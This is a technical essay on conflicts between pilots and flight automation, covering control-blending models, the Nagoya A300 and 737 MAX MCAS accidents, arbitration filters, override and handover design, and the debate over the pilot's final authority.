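Apart from a factor of two, this is a blend with λ = 0.5. The pilot wants to be at +10 and the machine's target is −10. Suppose each commands a climb rate equal to the remaining distance to its own target:

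$$u_{\text{pilot}} = 10 - x, \qquad u_{\text{machine}} = -10 - x$$

The aircraft settles at 0, where the pilot commands a climb of 10 metres per second and the machine commands a descent of 10. Neither reaches its target, and an outside observer would see steady level flight.

Now let only the machine accumulate its error over time, as the inner controllers that suffer from windup do:

$$u_{\text{machine}} = (-10 - x) + c\int (-10 - x)\,dt$$

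The machine's command now keeps changing until its own error is zero, so the aircraft can settle only at −10. There the pilot commands a climb of 20, twice as much as before, and the machine's accumulated total cancels all of it. With $c$ at 0.1 per second, the aircraft sinks about 6 metres in the first 20 seconds, slowly enough for a busy pilot to miss the cause.

A pilot who keeps adding pressure because the nose won't come down is doing roughly what the integral does. If both increase their commands at the same rate, the aircraft stays at 0 while the opposing commands each grow from 10 to 20 after ten seconds and to 30 after twenty. This balance lasts until one side reaches the limit of its controls.

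| Who accumulates error | Where the aircraft settles | Pilot's command | Machine's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Machine only | −10 | +20 | −20 |
| Both, with limits of 25 for the pilot and 40 for the machine | 0 for 15 seconds, then towards −10 | +25 | −25 |

In the last row, whichever side has more control power left decides where the aircraft goes. Being right about the target doesn't help.

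Delay can make the aircraft oscillate even when the pilot and the automation have the same target. A controller that responds with a gain of $k$ to where the aircraft was τ seconds ago will eventually settle only if $k\tau$ is below π/2, or about 1.57. With a gain of 1 per second and a delay of 1 second, it overshoots but settles. Two such controllers acting together have a combined gain of 2 per second, so $k\tau$ is 2 and the swings grow, even though each controller would settle alone. If the pilot's response is delayed but the machine's is not, the swings always die out in this model as long as the machine's gain is at least as high as the pilot's.

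The pilot's own adaptation can also cause oscillation. Suppose a pilot reacts with a delay of 0.6 seconds and a gain of 2, so the product of the two is 1.2. A blend with λ = 0.5 halves the effect of the stick, so the pilot learns to move it twice as far, with a gain of 4. If the automation then disengages, the aircraft receives the full gain of 4 and the product rises to 2.4. The pilot's corrections now make the swings worse until the pilot readjusts to the old gain.

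### China Airlines Flight 140

An airliner crash in Japan followed the model closely. According to the official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996), an Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya on the evening of 26 April 1994 with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, just below the knob of the thrust lever. This engaged go-around mode, which raises thrust and guides the aircraft into a climb so that the crew can abandon a landing. The captain told him to disengage the mode, and the first officer pushed the nose down to get back to the approach path.

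Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. The investigators could not establish which pilot. They thought the crew probably wanted help regaining the path, but go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began to command a climb.

The tail of this aircraft has two pitch controls. The elevators are hinged to the back of the horizontal stabiliser, and the whole stabiliser can also tilt. When a pilot pushed hard enough on the control column, a mechanism disconnected the autopilot from the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser and kept tilting it to bring the aircraft back to the planned climb. In the model, the stabiliser's position corresponds to the machine's accumulated error.

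| Seconds after the autopilots engaged | Elevators (nose-down) | Stabiliser (nose-up) | Pitch of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5° | 5.3° | 5.3° |
| 7 | 5.6° | 6.7° | 4.6° |
| 13 | 6.0° | 9.5° | 1.8° |
| 19 | 8.5° | 12.3° | 3.5° |
| 31 (autopilots switched off) | 9.9° | 12.3° | 5.5° |
| 45 (captain takes over) | 14.1° | 12.3° | 10.6° |
| 53 | 14.1° | 12.3° | 21.5° |

The nose came down for the first 13 seconds, partly because the first officer was also reducing thrust, and pushing must have seemed to work. But the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabiliser one degree has much more effect than moving the elevators one degree. By 19 seconds the stabiliser was close to its nose-up limit. The elevators could move only to 15 degrees, and the captain later used nearly all of that range.

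The first officer apparently pressed the trim switch three times, which would normally have moved the stabiliser back, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is engaged. He then switched the autopilots off and told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. In the model, disconnecting the automation removes its command at once. Here the autopilots' accumulated command had moved the stabiliser, which stayed in position after they were switched off.

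Eight seconds later, another automatic function raised thrust to maximum, as it does on the A300 when the wing gets too close to a stall. With the stabiliser so far out of position, the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward, briefly reduced thrust, and then gave up the landing and applied full power. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever. Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died.

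The cockpit display showed go-around mode, and the captain pointed this out twice after the autopilots came on, but the crew seem not to have known what the autopilot would do in that mode if someone pushed against it. The Commission suggests that the captain may have expected to overpower the autopilot, as he could on the Boeing 747s he had flown. The A300 also lets pilots use the column to help the autopilot join the approach path, which may have encouraged the same belief. The manual warned against overriding the autopilot in go-around mode, but it also described the override as protection against an autopilot behaving abnormally, and it didn't explain how to tell the two situations apart.

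The aircraft had no warning for two opposed pitch commands. Its original design sounded an alert whenever the stabiliser moved. British regulators asked for less of this noise during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it from autopilot flight altogether. After the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended an alert for any stabiliser movement, whatever had commanded it.

Similar conflicts between crews and autopilots over the stabiliser had occurred in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus recommended a software change that would disconnect the autopilot if the pilot pushed firmly on the control column in go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines had planned to install it when the computers next needed repair, and the Commission considered that the change would have prevented the conflict. The Commission listed twelve factors, including poor coordination between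 the pilots, so the autopilot's design is only part of the explanation.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

At Nagoya the autopilot worked as designed but in a mode the crew did not want, whereas in the 737 MAX crashes the automation acted on a false measurement. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024) explain in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* that the MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser nose-down when the angle of attack passed about 17 degrees. At low speed, each activation moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The original version read only one angle-of-attack sensor and could activate repeatedly.

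On Lion Air Flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so any true angle above about −4 degrees looked like an approaching stall to MCAS. The autopilot at Nagoya would have stopped trimming once the aircraft was following the commanded climb. MCAS had no such stopping point within normal flight, so its nose-down commands would continue as long as its activation conditions lasted.

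According to the flight recorder, MCAS trimmed the nose down 17 times in a little over four minutes after the flaps came up, for between one and seven seconds at a time, and the crew trimmed it up again. In one case, six seconds of MCAS took the trim setting down to 4.67 units, and the captain needed eight seconds of nose-up trim to bring it to 6.27. For most of this time he kept up, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. But countering MCAS took attention while the first officer was searching for and reading a checklist about unreliable airspeed, air traffic control kept giving new headings, and a stall warning shook the captain's control column. MCAS was not in the flight manual or the crew's training.

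According to Curran and colleagues, the captain recovered the aircraft 21 times in a row before handing control to the first officer, who could not recover it. All 189 people aboard died. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false angle-of-attack reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

As at Nagoya, the automation was commanding the stabiliser, and once the stabiliser had moved far enough, the elevators could not overcome it. But while the Nagoya crew mostly held a push as the stabiliser moved steadily against them, the Lion Air captain undid each movement and MCAS repeated it after a pause. Someone looking only at the average trim setting could easily have missed the conflict on the Lion Air flight.

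The paper wrongly says that the original MCAS had no switch for cutting off its control of the stabiliser. On the same aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, a different crew stopped the repeated activations by moving the stabiliser trim switches to cut-out. The accident crew had the same switches but did not recognise that the situation called for using them. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors, and that Boeing's design started a chain of events that would not have ended in a crash without the others.

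### Testing old and new versions of MCAS

Boeing's redesign of MCAS largely gave the pilot priority over the automation. In a 2019 statement, Boeing said that the system would now activate only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never command more than the pilot could overcome with the control column.

Curran and colleagues argue that both versions have the same flaw, because each fixes in advance whether the pilot or the automation prevails when they disagree. They rebuilt both from public documents and tested them in an open-source flight simulator with a scripted pilot. In some tests, they fed MCAS false angle-of-attack readings that were stuck at one value, offset by a constant or drifting gradually. In others, the sensors were right and the pilot pulled the aircraft into a stall.

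With the old version of MCAS, a false reading large enough to trigger the system made the simulated aircraft unrecoverable when the pilot took 5 seconds to react. In tests that varied how long the fault lasted, the third activation was fatal. With the new version, the aircraft survived every fault in a single sensor. The new version would still miss the error if both sensors were wrong by a similar amount, because it checks them only against each other.

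The new MCAS did worse than the old one when the pilot was at fault. After a pull-up to 50 degrees, the old version gave the simulated pilot 5.63 seconds to begin recovering. The new one gave about 3.9 seconds because it no longer repeated its nose-down command. US certification rules assumed that pilots respond to such failures within 3 seconds, but the paper cites an FAA handbook that treats 4 seconds as common. Removing the repeated command keeps a faulty MCAS from wearing the pilot down, but it also makes a working MCAS less useful to a pilot who needs it. However, a nose-up attitude of 50 degrees is extreme for an airliner, and we can't infer from this result how often the lost time would matter.

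The scripted pilot is the weak part of the study. He corrects the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which takes 18 turns per degree, so undoing 2.5 degrees takes 45 turns. MCAS activates again after 11 seconds, and the script allows only 3.5 turns a second, or about 38 turns in that time, so he would fall behind even if he reacted instantly. The Lion Air captain used electric trim and kept control through 21 activations. The exact reaction times therefore reflect this script more than real pilots, though the comparison between the two designs is more believable because both were tested with the same script.

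Their own proposal, SA-MCAS (for semi-autonomous MCAS), tries to work out which side has the better evidence:

1. Software estimates the angle of attack from other measurements in two ways, one using the aircraft's velocity and the other a model of its lift.
2. It keeps the estimate only if the two methods agree.
3. It compares each physical sensor with the estimate and discards any sensor that is too far off.
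4. If a surviving reading indicates a stall, MCAS acts, as often as necessary. If no reading survives, it does nothing.

In the simulations, SA-MCAS avoided false activations in every sensor fault tested and gave the stalling pilot about as much time as the old version had. The algorithm doesn't take the pilot's command as an input, although Curran and colleagues describe it as an arbiter that chooses between pilot and machine. It checks the machine's measurements, and if they pass, the machine acts regardless of what the pilot is doing. This check would have helped in both MAX crashes, where the measurement was false, but not at Nagoya, where the autopilot's sensors were fine and the disagreement was over whether to land. The check also relies on estimates from other sensors, which can fail together with the ones being checked.

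### What a learned controller would add

Engineers wrote every rule that the A300 autopilot and MCAS followed, and investigators could explain afterwards why the stabiliser moved. The evidence comes from conventional systems like these, so the differences that learning would make are inferred from how learned controllers work.

One cause of conflict is that a network trained to fly alone treats the pilot's inputs as disturbances. Its training typically includes random gusts, and it learns to cancel whatever pushes the aircraft away from its target. If a pilot pushes the nose down, the network detects an unexpected pitch change, much as it would in a gust, and corrects it. The more robust its training has made it against disturbances, the more effectively it will resist the pilot.

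Whether a learned controller resists with growing force depends on its design. A network that reads only the current state cannot add up error over time, so on its own it would reach the model's first kind of stand-off, in which the opposing commands hold steady. A network with memory, or one whose inputs include a running total of its error, can learn to accumulate error even though nobody wrote an integral into it. Even a network without memory often sends its commands to a conventional inner controller that has an integral.

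Showing the network the pilot's stick position does not settle the matter, because what it does with the information depends on the reward. In the small model, suppose training rewards only closeness to −10. The best use of the pilot's command is then to subtract it:

$$u_{\text{machine}} = -10 - x - u_{\text{pilot}}$$

The pilot's command drops out of the sum, so the aircraft goes to −10 whatever the pilot does with the stick, and there is no struggle to notice. The copilots trained by Reddy and colleagues or by Schaff and Walter avoid this to the extent that they are trained to follow the pilot, which Reddy and colleagues do through feedback about the goal and Schaff and Walter through a penalty on corrections.

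A learned controller also has no mode for the pilot to read. At Nagoya, the display at least showed "go-around", and a pilot who knew the aircraft well could have worked out from that what the automation would do. A trained policy may climb in one situation and descend in a slightly different one without entering any named mode. Engineers can display its planned path, which would probably help more than an invented mode name, but the display is only as accurate as the prediction behind it.

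Finally, the learned controller's behaviour can change. A controller that keeps learning in flight adapts to the pilot while the pilot is adapting to it, so neither can rely on the other to respond the same way each time. Freezing the network before flight avoids this, but the next software version may respond differently to the same push. The pilot's habits from the old version are then wrong, as in the example of the pilot who had doubled the stick movements.

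### When the limits drift with the fault

A safeguard that reduces the machine's assistance when the pilot is working too hard can fail if the assistance itself changes the pilot's effort. Suppose a rule allows assistance as long as the pilot's effort stays within 20% of its recent average. Faulty assistance that raises the effort by 15% is allowed, and once the average catches up, so is another 15% increase. After five such increases, the pilot is working twice as hard as at the start, and the rule has never reduced the assistance.

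In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz show that an arbitration method they had proposed in 2025 has this weakness, and offer a repair. Both methods limit the automation's command, which the aircraft adds to the pilot's. They measure workload from the pilot's command $y$ and how fast it is changing:

$$w = y^2 + \dot y^2$$

The older method kept $w$ inside a band that adjusted to the task, but it calculated the band from the aircraft's actual state. In a simulated fault where the assistance drifted steadily away from zero, the fault changed that state, the band moved with it, and the growing command got through.

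The new method calculates the band from a flight that the automation cannot touch. At the moment the assistance comes on, software starts a simulated copy of the aircraft and pilot, and this copy flies the same task with no help. The permitted workload follows the copy's workload, with a margin. A further limit keeps the real aircraft and pilot close to the copy. If $e$ is the difference between the real state and the copy's, the limit is

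$$b = \eta^2 - e^{\mathsf T} W e \ \ge\ 0$$

where η sets how far apart they may drift and the matrix $W$ weights the different parts of the state. As in a nearest-command filter, the software searches for the smallest change that satisfies this limit and the two edges of the workload band, but it changes the automation's command and leaves the pilot's alone.

Zero assistance is always among the permitted answers, so the search can never come up empty. The reason lies in the choice of $W$. With no assistance,

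$$\dot b = \lVert S e \rVert^2 \ \ge\ 0$$

where $S$ picks out the effect of the difference on the pilot's command and its first two rates of change. A squared length cannot be negative, so the margin $b$ never shrinks once the help stops. The workload band has a weaker guarantee. Without assistance the workload can still move towards an edge of the band, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it can approach, and it cannot cross. All this assumes that the pilot and aircraft are stable together without help, which is reasonable for a trained pilot in a healthy aircraft.

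### What the filter saved and what it cost

Uzun and Yildiz tested the method on a simplified F-16 model in which a simulated pilot had to make the pitch angle follow a slowly varying target. The assistance was a copy of the pilot model. They then corrupted the copy in four ways. The table gives the change in average (root-mean-square) tracking error compared with the pilot alone, whose error was about 3.5 degrees.

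| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter | Share of time the filter changed the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Drifting steadily away from zero | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Reversed in sign | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

The reversed assistance is the most direct case of conflict, because the machine opposes whatever the pilot does. The filter removed most of the harm, but not all. The amplified assistance made the system unstable without the filter, but with the filter it helped slightly more than normal assistance did. Its inputs were in a useful direction but far too strong, and the filter reduced them.

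In the first row, normal assistance cut the error by 30.2%, and the filter removed more than half of that benefit. The filter cannot distinguish good help from bad because it measures how far the flight has moved from what the pilot would have done alone, and good help moves it too. Uzun and Yildiz partly defend this, arguing that a pilot whose workload falls too low may lose track of the situation, which is why the band has a lower edge as well as an upper one. In these tests, however, the limit on distance from the copy was usually the one that mattered, so the results provide little evidence about whether managing workload is useful in itself. A larger η would keep more of the benefit but also let through more of the harm.

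The simulated pilot is a linear formula with a gain of 3, a lead of 0.2 seconds to represent anticipation and a lag of 0.6 seconds to represent slow muscles. No human took part. The copy used the same formula, so it predicted the unassisted flight perfectly. Real pilots tire, change tactics and, judging by the small model, push differently when something pushes back. The software also needs information about the target the pilot is following, including how it will change from moment to moment. This is easy to supply in a tracking exercise, but at Nagoya the conflict arose because the pilots were aiming for the runway while the automation was set to climb.

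Gusts are a further difficulty because the only outside input in the equation for the difference between the real flight and the copy is the automation's command. In rough air, the real aircraft would move away from the copy even if the automation had no fault, and the filter might then restrict the automation's help when the pilot could most use it. Restarting the copy from the real state every few seconds would reduce this problem, but it would also let slow faults through again, because each new copy would start from a flight the automation had already altered.

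The method does not depend on how the automation produces its commands, so in principle it could restrain a neural network as easily as a formula, though the tests did not include a neural network. It does depend on the automation having no effect once its assistance is set to zero. In the F-16 model, the automation's command drops out of the sum as soon as the software sets it to zero, but on the A300, switching off the autopilots left the stabiliser at 12.3 degrees nose-up. A filter that could only cut off the autopilot's commands at that point would have left the crew with the same problem. On such an aircraft, the filter would have to limit the stabiliser's movement from the start or move the stabiliser back.

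## How does the pilot take control back, and should the pilot always be able to?

An override is a pilot action that defeats or disconnects the machine's command. In a blend, it sets the machine's share, λ, to 0. In a copilot like the one Reddy and colleagues trained, it sets the pilot tolerance, α, to 1. The override does not undo what the machine has already done, such as moving the stabiliser at Nagoya.

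Pushing the stick harder may not override a learned copilot, because the network takes the stick as one of its inputs and a harder push only gives it a different input to correct. To take back control, the pilot needs a signal that bypasses the network.

### Buttons, forces and single axes

The clearest way for a pilot to signal that they are taking control back is to press a disconnect button. The US rule for transport aeroplanes, in eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires an autopilot disconnect button on each pilot's control wheel and another on the thrust levers for the autothrust, which sets engine power. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), adds that pilots should be able to find the autopilot button without looking and press it without shifting their grip.

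Making the disconnect button easy to reach also makes it easy to press by accident. SKYbrary's *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* (2025) lists accidental presses and unintended trim inputs among the causes of disconnections the crew did not want. The danger is that nobody is flying the aircraft after such a disconnection, so the rule requires a light and a sound that differ from every other cockpit warning.

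A force threshold lets the pilot override the autopilot by applying enough force to the controls. Under FAA guidance, the autopilot should disengage when a pilot clearly means to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the column while getting into the seat. On some aircraft, a threshold of 25 pounds of force (about 11 kilograms) has proved suitable outside the approach. Some aircraft have higher thresholds for approach and landing, where an unwanted disconnection would do more harm.

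However, force is a poor measure of intention. A startled pilot can pull past the threshold without having decided to take over, while a pilot who deliberately pushes with 20 pounds of force stays below it and the autopilot keeps flying. The rule therefore prohibits the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. For example, under the guidance, automatic trim should not run against a pilot who is pushing below the threshold. At Nagoya in 1994, the autopilot's trim did run against a pilot's push. The rule's present wording dates from 2006.

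A designer can also let the pilot take over by moving the stick past a set threshold. This needs no force sensor, but turbulence can shake the pilot's hand past a low threshold. Pilots also steer by moving the stick, so small corrections near the threshold could switch the machine on and off repeatedly. The A320 avoids this by locking its sidesticks in neutral while the autopilot flies. According to FlyByWire, a project that simulates the aircraft, enough force unlocks the stick, disengages the autopilot and triggers an alert.

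A pilot who overrides only one axis leaves the machine in control of the others. Under the FAA guidance, for example, autothrust may stay engaged while the pilot moves the thrust levers against it, if this is safe. This helps a pilot who wants a little more power, but it can be dangerous if the pilot forgets what is still automatic. If a pilot takes over pitch during a descent and pulls up while the machine holds the engines near idle, the aircraft climbs and loses speed.

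A learned controller could make this worse. If it was trained to command both pitch and power, it learned to set power to suit its own pitch commands. A pilot who takes over only pitch can put the controller in situations that its training didn't cover, while it is still setting the power.

A partial override is dangerous when the pilot mistakes it for a full one. At Nagoya, the first officer's push overpowered the autopilot on the elevators, but the autopilot stayed engaged and kept tilting the stabiliser nose-up. An override should therefore either give the pilot every control that affects the same motion or show which ones remain automatic.

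### Two pilots on the controls

Airliners already have to arbitrate between two human pilots. On Airbus aircraft with sidesticks, the computers add the two pilots' inputs and limit the total to what one stick could command at full deflection. If one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes halfway forward, the aircraft receives half back. If both pull halfway back, it receives full back. Below that limit, the sum is twice the average at λ = 0.5, so if two pilots steer around opposite sides of a tower with equal and opposite inputs, the aircraft still flies straight at it.

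The remedy is a priority button, which a pilot presses and holds to cancel the other stick. If both pilots press, the last one to do so wins, according to *A320 Dual input and side-stick priority*, a thread on a pilots' forum. For the A350, the FAA required that either pilot be able to correct or override the other without unsafe effects, and that the aircraft show clearly which stick is active. The button does not help when neither pilot realises that both are flying, or when each keeps taking priority back from the other.

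*Dual inputs*, by the French accident investigators BEA, shows that linked control columns do not remove the problem. On 5 May 2022, the co-pilot of an Air France Boeing 777 abandoned an approach to Paris and raised the nose quickly. The captain was surprised and pushed it down. Both pilots were on the controls for 53 seconds, and for 12 of those seconds their opposing forces were strong enough to separate the two columns. The columns can separate so that one stays free if the other jams. Once they have separated, the 777 averages their positions.

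The ATR 72, a turboprop airliner, gives each pilot the elevator on one side of the tail. Near Sydney in 2014, an ATR 72 was gaining speed, so the captain took hold of the controls without telling the co-pilot. Unaware of this, the co-pilot made an opposite input. The columns separated, and the resulting manoeuvre exceeded the aircraft's load limit and seriously damaged its tail.

After the Paris incident, the airline searched its flight data for simultaneous inputs. In 2022 it found 0.4 cases per 1,000 flights on its 777s, mostly brief corrections during take-off or landing. The reported rate on its Airbus fleet was 0.44, but those pilots had a "dual input" warning to prompt them to report. The BEA notes that aircraft with conventional controls generally have no such warning and rely on one pilot announcing "I have control", which often fails under stress. *AO-2014-032-SI-06*, from the ATSB's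 investigation of the Sydney accident, argues that dual inputs will keep happening and that training does not fix an aircraft's vulnerability to them.

A learned controller can't recognize a pilot's spoken takeover call unless engineers build that in, and the pilot can't see its inputs by glancing across the cockpit. Even trained crews with linked control columns can make opposing inputs for most of a minute, so a system that shares control between a pilot and a learned controller needs at least a clear priority rule and a warning when their commands oppose each other.

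### Handing over without a jump

When control passes from one controller to another, the command changes at once by the difference between their commands. If the machine is commanding 3 g in a turn and the pilot's stick is commanding 1 g, the command drops by 2 g when the pilot presses the disconnect button.

The US rule limits the disturbance that disengaging the autopilot may cause. In normal conditions, the disturbance may be only minor, such as slight discomfort for passengers. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may be significant, possibly with non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not take exceptional skill or strength. If a large disturbance is building up, for instance because the aircraft is badly out of trim, an alert should come before the disengagement under FAA guidance, a principle known as "bark before bite".

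One way to remove the jump is to fade λ from 1 to 0. Over two seconds, the command in the example falls by 1 g per second. But while λ fades, the aircraft receives a blend, with all the faults of blending. If the machine is rolling left at 20 degrees per second and the pilot overrides it to roll right at 20, the roll command is

$$20\,(1-\lambda) - 20\,\lambda = 20\,(1 - 2\lambda)$$

The aircraft rolls another 10 degrees to the left in the first second, then rolls back in the next. After two seconds it has the same bank angle as when the pilot pressed the button, but at 100 metres per second it is 200 metres closer to the tower.

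Another way is to start the new controller from the old one's output. A controller that accumulates error can match that output exactly. If the old controller is holding the elevator at 3 degrees and the new one would add 1 degree for the current error, software sets the new one's accumulated total to 2 degrees so that its output starts at 3.

A network without memory has no total to set, but software can add a correction that dies away:

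$$u(t) = u_{\text{new}}(t) + \left[u_{\text{old}}(0) - u_{\text{new}}(0)\right]e^{-t/T}$$

At the switch ($t = 0$), the command equals the old controller's last command. If the network's output is 1 g and the pilot was commanding 3 g at the switch, the resulting command is about 1.7 g after $T$ seconds. Unlike a fade of λ, this method does not use the old controller's output after the switch. A network with memory should also receive recent flight data before it takes over, so that its memory is not empty.

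Software can't set a human's starting state in this way, but cockpit design can help. The 777's autopilot moves the controls as it flies, so a pilot who takes over finds them where the autopilot left them. A stick that commands roll rate has a similar effect, because centring it commands the aircraft to hold its present bank.

Every method of smoothing also delays the new command. The delay is welcome in a routine handover but harmful when the pilot has overridden the controller to avoid a hazard. A designer could match the speed of the transfer to the pilot's action, with a slow fade after a button press and an immediate switch after a hard push on the stick. However, a pilot who pushes hard because they are startled would also trigger the immediate switch.

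### Using spare control travel to time the handover

Some autopilots hand control back when they can no longer cope, which may be the worst moment for the pilot to receive it. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, studied whether the movement left in the control surfaces could signal the need for help earlier. They call this the capacity for maneuver. For one control it is

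$$c = 1 - \frac{|u|}{u_{\max}}$$

where $u$ is the present control input and $u_{\max}$ its limit. An elevator at 15 degrees out of a possible 20 has a capacity of 0.25. At 20 degrees it has none, and the controller can push no harder, whatever its error.

In the first of two designs, a simple autopilot with fixed settings flies until a fault changes how the aircraft responds, and then the pilot takes over completely. Software smooths the capacity's rate of change and triggers the handover when the smoothed rate is more than three standard deviations from its average in normal flight. For the harsher of two faults, the average was 0.028 and the standard deviation 0.038, so the thresholds were 0.142 and −0.086.

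Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, tried this by using a joystick to keep a dot inside a circle that moved up and down on a screen. The harsh fault made the simulated aircraft more sluggish and added a delay of 0.2 seconds. Participants took over when they heard a sound, reacting in about a second. The table shows the average tracking error and how much it rose from the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after.

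| When the alert sounded | Tracking error | Rise in error after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Never (autopilot alone) | 478 | not reported |
| At once | 354 | 82 |
| After 1.1 s, when the trigger fired | 348 | 26 |
| After 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |

Taking over at any of these times was better than leaving the autopilot in control. The trigger's overall tracking error was no better than an immediate alert's, since the difference of 6 is well within the statistical uncertainty, but its error rose less after the fault. Eraslan and colleagues treat that rise as a measure of how smooth the handover was, but they measure it over the ten seconds starting at the fault, not at the handover. With the late alert, the failing autopilot was still flying for more than six of those seconds, so the figure of 216 partly measures the autopilot's own errors.

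With a milder fault, the trigger took 6.2 seconds to fire and the rise was about 200 whenever the alert sounded. Only three people flew that version, too few to show a small benefit.

The researchers had worked out the alert times beforehand in simulation, so the experiment tested when to alert people but not whether they can judge the remaining capacity themselves. The results also show that spare capacity alone is a poor measure of how well a controller is working. The autopilot that tracked worst kept the most capacity because it was not using its controls effectively. A learned controller that did too little in an unfamiliar situation would also have plenty of spare capacity.

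In the second design, the pilot never takes the stick. An adaptive autopilot, which adjusts its own settings in flight by fixed formulas and is not a trained network, flies a simulated F-16. The pilot sets one number, μ, that decides how hard the autopilot may use the last quarter of the control range. When the autopilot's desired input $u_{\text{want}}$ exceeds the start of that reserve, $u_{\text{res}}$, the input becomes

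$$u = \frac{u_{\text{want}} + \mu\,u_{\text{res}}}{1+\mu}$$

Suppose the limit is 3, the reserve starts at 2.25 and the autopilot commands 4.5. With μ at 1 the formula gives 3.4, which is over the limit, so the control saturates. With μ at 5 it gives 2.6, which leaves some capacity for the next fault. In exchange, the autopilot relaxes its target and follows the commanded altitude and speed less closely for a while.

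Ten people from the first experiment set μ with the joystick's throttle lever while two faults cut the control surfaces to 20% and then 15% of their normal effect. Altitude errors grew far less than with the autopilots alone. They increased by 0.0051 on the paper's scale when people set only μ, compared with 0.10 for a similar autopilot with μ fixed at 50. The increase was only 0.0036 when the autopilot also had an estimate of the fault's severity.

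The design is attractive because it gives the pilot influence without a handover, and so without a jump. But the experiment provides little evidence about human judgement. The researchers had taught the participants good values of μ for each single fault, and software estimated each fault's severity and showed it as a colour on the screen. A table of suitable values might have done as well as the participants, although the best values changed when faults combined. A fairer comparison would give the autopilot the same table.

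### The case for the pilot's final authority

The first argument for letting the pilot override everything is that the machine may be wrong in a way it can't detect. MCAS acted on a false sensor reading, and its commands would have been correct if the reading had been true. A learned controller adds errors from its training, which are harder to foresee than a failed sensor because engineers can list the sensors and work out what happens if each one fails, but they have no such list of the situations that a network handles wrongly.

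The second argument is that it seems unfair to hold pilots responsible for a flight they cannot control. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi, an academic adviser at the University of Hong Kong, warns that someone can be formally responsible for a decision yet lack the time, knowledge or tools to change it. The warning also weakens the argument, since a disconnect button is of little use to a pilot who has half a second to understand the problem.

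Existing rules rely heavily on the pilot. Under the rule for transport aeroplanes, an autopilot malfunction may not create hazardous deviations from the flight path, assuming the pilot begins to correct the problem within a reasonable time. For transport helicopters, eCFR's *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot. Removing the override would remove a safeguard that the rest of the design depends on.

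### The case for limits the pilot cannot override

Pilots also fail when they black out under high g, lose their sense of which way is up, or see the ground too late. Automatic ground collision avoidance has saved pilots in such states. Blackouts are a reason to let the system act without a pilot's command, but they are a weak argument against the pilot's right to override it, because an unconscious pilot cannot use that right.

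The harder case is a conscious pilot who is making strong but mistaken inputs. A disoriented pilot in cloud may feel that a correct recovery is rolling the aircraft over and fight it. In the Sydney accident, two conscious pilots, each with an understandable aim, made inputs that together overloaded the aircraft. A load factor limit that neither could exceed might have prevented the damage, but the aircraft had conventional controls with no computer to impose one.

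Some airliners already place firm limits on the pilot's control. According to the FAA, the Airbus A350's overspeed protection starts to raise the nose at 10 knots above the maximum operating speed. If the pilot releases the stick, the speed falls back below that maximum. If the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the speed settles about 10 knots below the design dive speed, a higher speed used in designing the structure. The pilot can therefore exceed the maximum operating speed but cannot reach the design dive speed, even on purpose. An anonymous commenter in the FAA's *Special Conditions* worried that pilots might not be able to counteract the system if it malfunctioned.

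Much of this dispute depends on who is more often right when the pilot and the machine disagree. Suppose that a real danger arises once in 100,000 flight hours, and that pilots override nine in ten false interventions and one in ten justified ones. If false interventions are as common as real dangers, nine out of ten overrides are correct, and blocking them would be a mistake. If false interventions happen once in 10 million hours, only about one override in twelve is correct. The aircraft would then be safer if the pilot could not override the machine, provided that blocking a correct override does as much harm as allowing a wrong one.

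The numbers are invented, but they show why the answer can differ between functions on the same aircraft. A limit on speed depends on a few measurements that engineers can duplicate and test. Nobody yet knows how often a learned controller would intervene wrongly over millions of flight hours, because none has flown that long. A firm limit also needs evidence about pilots, whose judgement is worst in the emergencies the limit is meant for.

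### Positions in between

A limit can yield to sustained force, as the 777's back pressure does near the edge of the flight envelope. This keeps accidental and momentary inputs from overriding the limit while barely reducing the pilot's authority. But as with the H-mode, steady force doesn't show that the pilot has judged the situation correctly. If the system waits two seconds to confirm that the force is sustained, it also delays correct overrides by two seconds.

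Monitoring software can also remove the machine's authority. According to *SE032*, a set of recommendations on autoflight design, autopilots should yield to significant force from the pilot, but their internal monitors should not disconnect them while they are properly correcting a deviation. A correct but unusual recovery by a learned controller would be hard for such a monitor to judge.

Another option is to let only functions that engineers have verified overrule the pilot. The pilot could always disconnect the learned controller, but a small module that enforces a few tested limits on both of them would stay on. A filter like Guardrails could do this. This looks like the most defensible arrangement for a learned controller today, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the network over the pilot. However, the pilot still couldn't override a mistake in the limits, such as a fence in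 the wrong place.

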